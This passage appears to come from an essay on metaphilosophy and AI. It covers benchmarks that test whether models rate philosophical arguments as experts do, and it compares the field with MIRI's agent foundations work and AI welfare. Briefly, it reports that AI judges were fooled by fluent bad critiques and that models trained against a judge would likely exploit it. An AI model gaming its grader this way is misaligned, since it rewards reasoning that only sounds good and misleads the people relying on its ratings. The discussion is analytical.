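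Measuring this is difficult because nobody has a set of correct answers to check against, so Cooper and colleagues had experts rate arguments instead of conclusions. You can often tell whether an objection to utilitarianism misses the point even if you don't know whether utilitarianism is true. Their 2025 dataset had 951 rated critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety.

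One of the texts is a supposed derivation of a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The problem is the second premise, which implies that whenever she thinks somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it. A bad critique instead objects that the first premise contains an "ought". But that premise only describes her belief, and you could accept it while thinking she is wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, three experts gave the bad critique 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

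Cooper and colleagues then compared how models and experts ranked critiques of the same text, counting a mistake as worse when the experts saw a bigger difference in quality. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, had 0.080. They also tested ten pairs in which one version of a model reasoned at length before answering and the other didn't. The extra reasoning lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. Most of the changes were small. Their best guess was that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over well. If so, that is evidence against the hope that AI will become competent at philosophy by default.

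By August 2026 there was a broader test. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined three benchmarks:

| Part of the index | Weight | What it tests | Estimated best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Whether a model rates arguments as experts do | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Whether a model's beliefs and preferences are consistent | 100 |
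| DTBench | 20% | Whether a model can solve problems in decision theory | About 100 |

The best possible total is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, got 73.6. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach the limit of LMCA in about a year.

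Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98 percent of DTBench's 407 scored questions, compared with the 40 percent that Epoch AI gives for random guessing. Those questions have answers that experts can agree on, such as what a given theory recommends. The test has another 130 questions about which theory a model prefers, including whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, but these aren't scored because they have no agreed answers. So a model could get full marks while making what Dai considers a serious mistake about Newcomb's problem.

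The other parts of the index have similar limits. The total view and the average view are both consistent, so an AI could apply either one to its two possible worlds and do well on ACCoRD. Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score measures how closely a model's overall ratings follow the experts' ratings. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. When several experts rated the same argument, they agreed well, but people from one small research community may share blind spots.

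These results also can't show directly how far philosophy lags behind other skills, since a score of 73.6 has no equivalent in mathematics, but they make an inevitable lag look less likely. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, on some of the expert ratings. This closed about half the gap in error between it and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, on arguments it hadn't seen. Longer training on one part of the data, using only 262 critiques, reduced its error from 0.111 to 0.053. If each critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate, which is typical for short texts, an expert could have rated them all in 22 to 66 hours.

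The same experiment points to a risk in the escalating ladder. Before training, the model scored 29 percent of the very bad critiques by other models at 0.9 or higher, but only 10 percent of equally bad ones by humans. It may have mistaken fluent writing for good reasoning, though the gap may also be partly due to the dataset, which included some model-written critiques because they had fooled other AI judges. After training, it gave none of the bad critiques such a high score. An AI grader that mistook fluency for good reasoning would reward the next generation for sounding clever. The researchers expect that models trained to score well with even the improved judge would find ways to exploit it.

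Opus 4.8 also made about a quarter fewer errors when it reasoned before answering. The test was small, but it suggests that the disappointing 2025 result may already be out of date.

### What waiting depends on

For waiting to cost little, all of these would have to be true:

1. People keep control of AI, so they can ask it for help and act on the answers.
2. AI becomes good enough at philosophy before anyone makes an irreversible decision that depends on it.
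3. People can tell good philosophical help from help that merely sounds good, or have sound reasons to trust it.
4. The people in power want the help, and competition leaves them enough time to use it.

The recent measurements are mostly relevant to the second condition, and they are fairly encouraging. They are also relevant to the third, since a model that can spot bad critiques could help people who can't, but only if those people have reason to trust its ratings. Testing a model's reasoning cannot show whether a government will wait for its answer.

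Before good help is available, someone may settle some questions in practice by making a choice that others can't easily reverse. Carlsmith names manipulation, space settlement, global governance and decision theory as possible examples.

| Question | How an early choice could settle it |
|---|---|
| When does persuasion become manipulation? | AIs influence the people who will judge later AIs |
| How many people should live in space, and how well off should they be? | The first settlers claim the resources and build |
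| Should AIs share political power? | Governments hand over powers they can't take back |
| How should an AI respond to threats and offers? | AIs with a bad decision theory make binding commitments |
| What makes an argument good? | Developers train AIs on one standard, then let them grade their successors |

In some of these cases, people could postpone the choice instead of answering the question. For example, governments could agree not to launch a ship to the distant star until they understand population ethics better. That would take more diplomacy than philosophy, although diplomats would need some reason to believe the question matters. Governments could also make any transfer of power to AI reversible. Forethought's interview about AI philosophy covered this option and the alternative of deliberately limiting humanity's future options.

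The question about manipulation is harder to postpone, since people are already talking to AIs. The last question in the table may be hard to postpone too, if developers start using AI judges to train other models' reasoning. Work on both questions would have some value even if you were confident that deferral will succeed, because it makes success more likely.

### If waiting works, is the neglect justified?

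If metaphilosophy can wait for better AI, most researchers would stay in their current areas even if work on it were fairly rewarded. There would be little reason to pay people for decades of work on a problem that AI could solve in a few months. Metaphilosophy would then be neglected mostly because working on it now has little value, except on the questions that can't wait.

But few people can be sure that deferring to better AI will work. Suppose each of the four conditions has an independent 80 percent chance of being true. People then keep control of AI in 80 percent of cases, and all four conditions hold in 41 percent. That leaves 39 percent in which people are in control but deferral fails, and a theory of good philosophy might make a big difference there. If present work has a 1 percent chance of producing one in time, it makes that difference in 0.39 percent of cases. If deferral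 had no chance of working, the figure would be 0.8 percent. So with these invented numbers, a fairly promising plan to wait only halves the value of starting now.

Someone who thinks deferral has a 95 percent chance of working if people keep control should instead cut the value by a factor of 20. This kind of difference could explain most of the disagreement between Dai and Thornley. Dai thinks it is enormously risky to go through the arrival of advanced AI without either solving metaphilosophy or making AI competent at philosophy, even with corrigible assistants. Thornley thinks those assistants are fairly likely to help a lot.

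Person B could do more than most people to narrow this disagreement by writing up their idea. If the idea is sound, a few weeks of writing could be worth more than years of other people's work on metaphilosophy. If it has a flaw, critics might find it, and B would lose a reason for expecting the problem to be easy. A fair reward would pay B for the write-up whether or not the idea is sound, but in 2023 B was too busy to write it.

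## Have similar fields grown once conditions changed?

Nobody can test how metaphilosophy would have grown with better funding over the last 15 years, but two other small fields that resembled it later received support it never had. Agent foundations, the search for exact definitions of concepts such as agency and rational choice, had money and staff at one institute for about a decade. AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems can suffer and what people would then owe them, went from a few essays to company staff and rules in about three years.

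### A decade of paid theory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came to agent foundations slowly. Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. By about 2003, Yudkowsky had decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment instead. He had no advanced AI to experiment on, so argument alone changed the organisation's direction. Whether the change corrected a mistake is still disputed, since Davidad has recently moved some way towards the original assumption.

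MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and released its first research agenda in 2014. Agent foundations is close to metaphilosophy because it also starts from concepts that people use but can't define. Updateless decision theory, Dai's idea of an agent that never updates its beliefs, is part of the same tradition.

One of the researchers' best-known results is logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Standard probability theory can't do this, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from her beliefs. Logical induction builds on the Dutch book argument. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

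Another result was functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, this means taking only the closed box. A leading philosophy journal accepted a MIRI paper on decision theory, so academics could see some of the progress too.

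MIRI had plenty of money for a group of its kind. MIRI (2019) reported spending about $6 million that year and expected its research team to reach 20 people in early 2020. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) put 2020 spending at slightly over $7.4 million and listed $4.38 million in support from Open Philanthropy. Nobody on the team needed tenure or a series of journal papers, and the mathematicians mostly decided for themselves what to study.

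Not all of this money went to agent foundations. From 2017 MIRI put more of its effort into a different, engineering-heavy programme. Over the decade, perhaps four people at a time worked publicly on agent foundations, which comes to about 40 person-years. That is far more time than anyone has spent on metaphilosophy for AI, but it is still not much for a subject at the limits of what people understand.

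### What the researchers could check

The researchers could check their proofs, but not whether they had chosen the right definitions. One of MIRI's problems was how to reason about impossible suppositions, such as what would happen if a program gave an output that it provably doesn't give. An agent that runs on a fixed program seems to need this kind of reasoning to compare the actions it won't take with the one it will. A reader of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion about recruiting mathematicians to AI safety, pointed out that nobody can examine an object that doesn't exist, so somebody has to decide by philosophical argument which properties it should have before mathematicians can take over. On this problem, at least, agent foundations lacked the philosophical groundwork that metaphilosophy also lacked.

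The engineering-heavy programme shows the risk of relying on a feeling of progress. In 2019 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said the research was going slower than he had hoped, but that he felt less confused each week. A year later he said it had "largely failed". He couldn't tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. The programme was separate from agent foundations and allowed more experiments. Metaphilosophers could run almost no experiments, so they should be at least as careful about counting reduced confusion as a research result.

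MIRI also cut itself off from some outside feedback. Its *2018 Update* (2018) explained that MIRI would no longer publish its research by default, partly for fear of helping people build dangerous AI sooner. Abram Demski, who worked on the agent foundations team, thinks secrecy slowed research considerably because outsiders couldn't respond to it. His *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* adds that it was never clear to him what would happen if the secret work succeeded. Metaphilosophers have less reason to hide their work, if Dai is right that it is unlikely to do harm. MIRI's record may therefore make theory without experiments look slower than it has to be.

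### Why MIRI stopped

By 2024 MIRI's leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI made public communication and policy its new top priority, to seek an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Later that year MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

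AI had advanced faster than some people at MIRI expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was nine years until artificial general intelligence. Politicians and the public had also been more receptive than MIRI expected. Bourgon had spoken at a US Senate forum that opened with a question about the probability of doomsday, which he wouldn't have predicted at the start of the year. So outreach to politicians and the public began to look more promising at about the same time that research began to look less so.

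MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in June 2024. According to *MIRI updates*, its leaders first considered changing the team's focus or letting it become an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella. In the discussion there, a staff member said MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. He still thought it was good that the work existed.

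MIRI's closure of the programme is fairly strong evidence that money isn't enough. The people who closed it had paid for it in advance for years, had helped to invent it and understood it better than almost any outside funder could. If the only problem were that outsiders fail to recognise good theory, MIRI should have been the least likely organisation to give up.

But the leaders' main complaint was about speed, and it depends on their forecasts. Someone who expects advanced AI to take longer, or thinks extinction is less likely, could look at the same results and carry on. Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human minds, perhaps by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people. This plan defers the problem to enhanced humans instead of better AI, and Person A had a similar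 plan for philosophy.

### Did they give up too early?

One reader of *MIRI updates* was surprised that an organisation asking for a pause wouldn't sponsor research to do during the pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people have a 10 percent chance of getting enough time to finish a piece of theory, and a 20 percent chance of succeeding if they get it. The chance of both is 2 percent. A campaign that adds 5 points to the chance of having enough time raises this to 3 percent, while research that adds 5 points to the chance of success raises it only to 2.5 percent. So a pessimist about time will prefer to campaign. But if all the researchers leave to campaign, and the chance of success falls from 20 to 5 percent, the chance of both drops to 0.75 percent, lower than if nobody had campaigned.

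Another reader at first thought dropping the team was "a really bad move", and drafted an open letter against it. He wanted the theory to be ready for a period when AI could help with the research. After talking to the team, he decided they would do better outside an organisation that had lost hope in their work.

A MIRI employee, speaking for himself in the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" for its time. He thought many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. If he is right, stopping in 2024 could still have made sense, since early results may have been easier to get than later ones. But it would be harder to argue that the subject was never tractable.

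The team struggled to find a new home. Demski had spent much of the first half of 2024 on the decision about its future, and then on grant applications and job searches. More than a month after losing his job, he still had no funding and asked readers for monthly donations. A new group applied for money on behalf of several former members but received relatively little. Because MIRI had employed such a large share of this very small field, a few leaders changing their minds had an enormous effect.

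Research on agent foundations continued, though. Iliad invited about 35 people to a five-day conference in March 2026, the third in its series (*Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*). Later that year, a group of researchers joined Resolution, a new alignment research non-profit. According to *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, they want to build on the tradition that produced logical induction and functional decision theory.

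They joined an organisation with far more money than MIRI ever had. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in basic funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant covers experiments as well as theory, so it isn't only for agent foundations. But in 2025 the same funder had advised most applicants to choose something other than foundational research on agency.

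Part of Resolution's case is that theory lets researchers automate more of the work, because it gives them better filters for deciding which directions to pursue. With a proof checker to filter an AI's output, a few theorists could get through far more ideas than MIRI's team could. Metaphilosophers would gain less from automation because they have nothing like a proof checker.

### How AI welfare got staff

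A decade ago, AI welfare was about as marginal as metaphilosophy. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, asked in 2014 whether simple programs that learn from rewards matter morally, and few people took up the question. Like metaphilosophy, AI welfare has a central question that no accepted test can settle. A language model can write that it is in pain because it was trained on what people wrote about pain, and philosophers and scientists disagree about what consciousness is.

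Many people first heard of the issue in 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, by Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, reports that about one in five American adults surveyed in 2023 thought some AI systems were already sentient.

That same year, Butlin, Long and colleagues published *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They took several scientific theories of consciousness and worked out what each would lead you to look for in a machine, without trying to decide which theory was true. For example, according to one theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace with limited room, where many specialised parts of the mind can use it. Researchers can examine whether an AI has such a workspace even if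 they doubt the theory. The report listed 14 such indicators. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one.

Organisations and jobs followed in 2024. Robert Long, one of the report's lead authors, helped start Eleos AI, a non-profit devoted to the subject, and Anthropic hired Kyle Fish to work on it full time. In November, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Long, Sebo and colleagues, argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would matter morally in the near future. It recommended that companies acknowledge the issue, start assessing their models and prepare policies.

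Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. In May it published a welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4, which included tests of which tasks the model chose or avoided. In August it let two of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users. Later that month Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, wrote that the study of AI welfare was premature and dangerous.

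The dispute had intensified by late 2026. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that on 8 October Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective 12 November. The rule covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, while Suleyman maintains that AIs are not conscious and don't suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he also argues models will become very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters.

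### What made the difference?

Public concern alone can't explain much. Lemoine's claims that a Google chatbot was sentient drew attention around the world in 2022, but Google fired him, and two more years passed before a leading AI company hired anyone to work on the question full time. Concern may have mattered indirectly, by making companies expect customers to ask about AI sentience soon.

The product decisions came too late to have started the growth. Anthropic let its models leave abusive conversations almost a year after it hired Fish, so the decision looks more like a result of having staff than the reason for hiring them. It probably helped the growth afterwards, because outsiders could see and object to something the research had led to.

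A willing employer and a list of things to measure are more likely explanations. The list of indicators appeared about a year before Fish's appointment, so somebody in that job would have work to do on the first day. But the report was available to every AI company, and they didn't all respond in the same way. Anthropic already had leaders willing to take the question seriously, and the people who wrote the reports were ready to advise them. With only one clear early case, it's hard to tell how much the employer mattered and how much the measurements did.

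Fish's tests can show that a model avoids certain tasks, but not that it is better off for avoiding them, so the central question remained open. AI welfare therefore grew without the kind of feedback that metaphilosophy is supposedly held back by lacking. It did have useful work that people could do without answering that question. For example, if there is a 2 percent chance that a model suffers in abusive conversations, it may be worth letting the model end them, because this costs the company very little.

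Metaphilosophy has few precautions of this kind. A company could train its models to present several views on a disputed question, or a government could keep a decision reversible, but neither would need a theory of philosophical reasoning. The nearest equivalent to the list of indicators is the expert-rated set of arguments that Cooper and colleagues use to test models. If the field develops as AI welfare did, a company might hire someone to improve its models' scores on such tests. That person would be working on philosophical competence, but might turn to metaphilosophy after finding that the experts couldn't explain their ratings.

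Metaphilosophy also lacks a victim who easily attracts sympathy. Many people can imagine a chatbot suffering and feel sorry for it, even if they doubt that it does suffer, but it is much harder to feel sorry for a civilisation that adopts the wrong critical level in population ethics.

| | Agent foundations at MIRI | AI welfare | Metaphilosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Proofs check theorems, not definitions | Tests check behaviour, not feelings | Mostly critics and counterexamples |
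| Visible progress | Theorems and papers, though much stayed secret | Reports, model assessments, company rules | Very little |
| Money | Several million dollars a year for MIRI as a whole | Company salaries and some grants | No known full-time post |
| Perceived solvability | Hopeful at first, later too slow | Main question open, but precautions available | Low, even among some who think it important |
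| Urgency | High, which counted against slow research | Models in use today may be affected | Disputed, because many people would wait for better AI |

MIRI's leaders gave up slow research because they thought time was too short for it. Urgency had the opposite effect in AI welfare, where people think today's models might already matter morally and so see a reason to start at once. If Carlsmith is right that the question of where persuasion becomes manipulation can't wait, it could be the part of metaphilosophy most like AI welfare, since companies have to decide how persuasive to let their models be.

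AI welfare's growth also doesn't prove that the work is valuable. More staff and reports have not brought agreement on whether any model feels anything, and if Suleyman is right, the field has grown in a harmful direction. Spending on a subject can be too high because of fashion or too low because of neglect. The agent foundations team lost its employer and most of its income in 2024, but this had no bearing on whether its theorems were true.

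### The fields nobody remembers

Two cases are a very small sample, and not a random one, because both fields became large enough to leave behind reports, job titles and public arguments. Suppose 20 small philosophical subjects each found one willing employer, and 18 disappeared within a few years without anyone writing their history. Someone who looked only at the two survivors would conclude that a willing employer is what a field needs, even though 90 percent of the subjects that had one failed.

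The cases aren't fully independent either. Agent foundations and AI welfare share some donors and readers, and much of the work on both has taken place in the same circles around effective altruism and the San Francisco Bay Area. A change of mood in those circles could make both fields grow or shrink at once, whatever their merits.

A funder could get better evidence by listing 20 neglected philosophical questions about AI now, before anyone knows which will attract support. For each, she would record whether researchers could study it with measurements, whether an employer is interested in it, and whether a decision depends on it. In five years she could see which had grown, and her list would still include those that hadn't.
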